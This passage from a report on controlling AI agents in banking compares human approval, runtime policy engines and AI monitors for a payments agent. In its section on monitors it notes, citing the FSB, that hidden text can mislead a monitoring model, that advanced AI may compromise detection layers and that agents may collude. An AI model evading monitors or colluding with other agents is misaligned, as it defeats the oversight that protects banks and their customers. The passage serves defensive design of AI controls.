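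The main objection is that a formal review step can catch very little. *Model Risk Management for Agentic AI* argues that people can't review as fast as agents work and that they see only final results or compressed summaries, so they may miss a mistake the agent made in an earlier step. GFMA wants supervisors to judge oversight by whether it works in practice, not by whether a review step formally exists. It also opposes wording that would require human oversight for every use.

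GFMA's test is the right one, but it doesn't justify removing people from payments. A poor catch rate is a reason to give the clerk fewer payments to check and better evidence, such as a phone call to the supplier about each changed account. Automation can also gradually deskill staff, and DIGIT reports that the FSB's final text lists this among the risks of AI. If software makes the decisions for three years, the bank may have nobody left who can take over when the software fails.

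### The case for automatic enforcement

The firms behind SAFR start from the problem that AI agents can act faster than people can practically intervene. The Monetary Authority of Singapore's announcement describes this problem, as reported in The Edge Singapore's *MAS partners industry to develop safeguards for AI agents in finance*. A-Team Insight's *MAS Moves Agentic AI Governance From Model Oversight to Runtime Control* presents the framework as a response to it, citing the scale of agents' work as well as its speed.

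*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) shows in more detail how such a check can work. Its system, FORGE, runs alongside an existing agent.

1. FORGE records messages, tool calls and their results, and notes which of these could have influenced which.
2. When the agent proposes an action, FORGE holds it and gathers the facts that the rules need.
3. A rule engine decides. The rules use Datalog, a logic language simple enough that the engine always reaches an answer.
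4. FORGE releases the action if a rule allows it and no rule denies it. Otherwise it blocks the action and tells the agent why.

The record of an agent's actions allows rules about sequences of actions, which permissions can't enforce. For example, *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* describes a rule that scores the risk of each outgoing message by the most sensitive data the agent has accessed during the task. If the agent has accessed a confidential contract ranked three on a scale of four, any later email to an outsider scores 0.75, even if its text looks harmless. Another rule blocks the email until the record contains a person's approval.

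These checks can be both fast and effective. The prototype in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reaches a decision in less than a millisecond because it works out the consequences of its rules when it loads them, then only looks up the answer. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) reports that a system called PCAS raised compliance with policy from 48% to 93% across leading models, with no violations in the runs it monitored. The compliance rate and the violation count seem to measure different things, since zero violations would otherwise mean 100% compliance.

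But even a perfect engine enforces only the rules it has. It is also a new common cause of failure, because a bank that puts its limits, duplicate checks and account checks in one engine can lose them all to one bad update. It would be safer to keep a few crude limits, such as the daily cap, in the payment system as well.

Outsiders may also be unable to tell what the engine enforces. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes that firms publish a statement of what each agent may do and how well they have tested those limits. Without this statement, runtime controls enforce limits that "no outside party can inspect", but the statement cannot enforce the limits itself. A supervisor could compare the statement with the runtime controls and ask why a stated limit was missing from the engine.

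The speed argument is also weak for the payments agent, because it makes only one proposal a minute and its riskiest payments can wait a day. JPMorgan Chase's design and SAFR both combine automatic controls with human approval for some actions. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which payments a person should see, and a bank can settle that by running test invoices and counting clerk hours.

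### AI monitors as an added layer

Some agent behaviour is too fast for people to monitor and too varied for fixed rules to cover. The FSB's draft says that an agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps and make a mistake in any of them, and that AI may have to do some of the monitoring. People would respond to its alerts, and the firm would remain accountable. Some securities regulators are already experimenting with "AI as a judge", in which one AI system assesses another, according to The Asian Banker's account of a May report by IOSCO, their international association.

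Of the controls, a monitor comes closest to doing what a suspicious clerk does. It can read every step at any hour and, unlike a rule engine, can flag things that nobody wrote a rule about. For example, it might flag an email from the cleaning company because its style differs from the previous 40.

However, hidden text can also mislead a second model that reads it while monitoring the agent. The FSB warns in its draft that advanced AI can sometimes compromise certain layers of defence, such as detection, and that agents may collude with each other. A second model is therefore a poor choice for the last control before a payment is sent.

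Monitors also add to the false alarms from other controls. If a bank makes 10,000 genuine payments a month and three controls each wrongly hold a different 1% of them, staff have 300 payments to sort out, which takes 15 hours at three minutes each. Staff who deal mostly with false alarms may start releasing every held payment.

The way a bank connects the monitor matters more than the model it picks. If the monitor can hold a payment but can't release one that another control has stopped, its mistakes cause delays but don't directly let money out. If it replaces the clerk, every payment it wrongly passes can be a loss. The bank should also buy the monitor from a different provider, give it records that the agent can't write to, and test it on bad payments that both the rule and the clerk missed. In the forgery example, 2.8 payments got past both. A monitor that caught half of those would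 be worth having even if its overall catch rate were mediocre.

### Tasks that need only one strong control

All of this assumes that the agent can cause a serious loss. Suppose the bank has another agent that only sorts incoming invoices into folders for different departments. It can read one mailbox and move messages within it, but it can't delete or send anything. If it misfiles 1% of 10,000 invoices a month and each takes five minutes to fix, fixing them all takes about eight hours. A clerk who spent 30 seconds approving each move would need 83 hours, so even if the clerk caught every error, approval would take ten times as much work as it saved.

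Narrow permissions are enough here because they cap the damage, and the remaining errors are easy to reverse. A bank can check those permissions with the credential test from section 3. One tested limit of this kind may protect the bank better than three controls that all depend on somebody paying attention.

The industry and some regulators want rules that reflect this. GFMA argues that manual review adds no value for some low-risk uses, and that automatic controls, alerts and independent tests can work better. JPMorgan Chase suggests periodic spot-checks. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, favours lighter regulation of low-risk AI, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Bowman*. She chairs the FSB committee that received the industry's comments.

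The danger is that a firm labels an agent "low-risk" once and then gives it more to do without reassessing it. Someone will eventually ask for the sorting agent to email suppliers whose invoices lack an order number. With that small addition, the agent could send a confidential invoice to a stranger, and nobody can reverse a leak. The firm can guard against this by tying the lighter controls to the agent's exact list of permissions, so that adding the email tool automatically ends the exemption.
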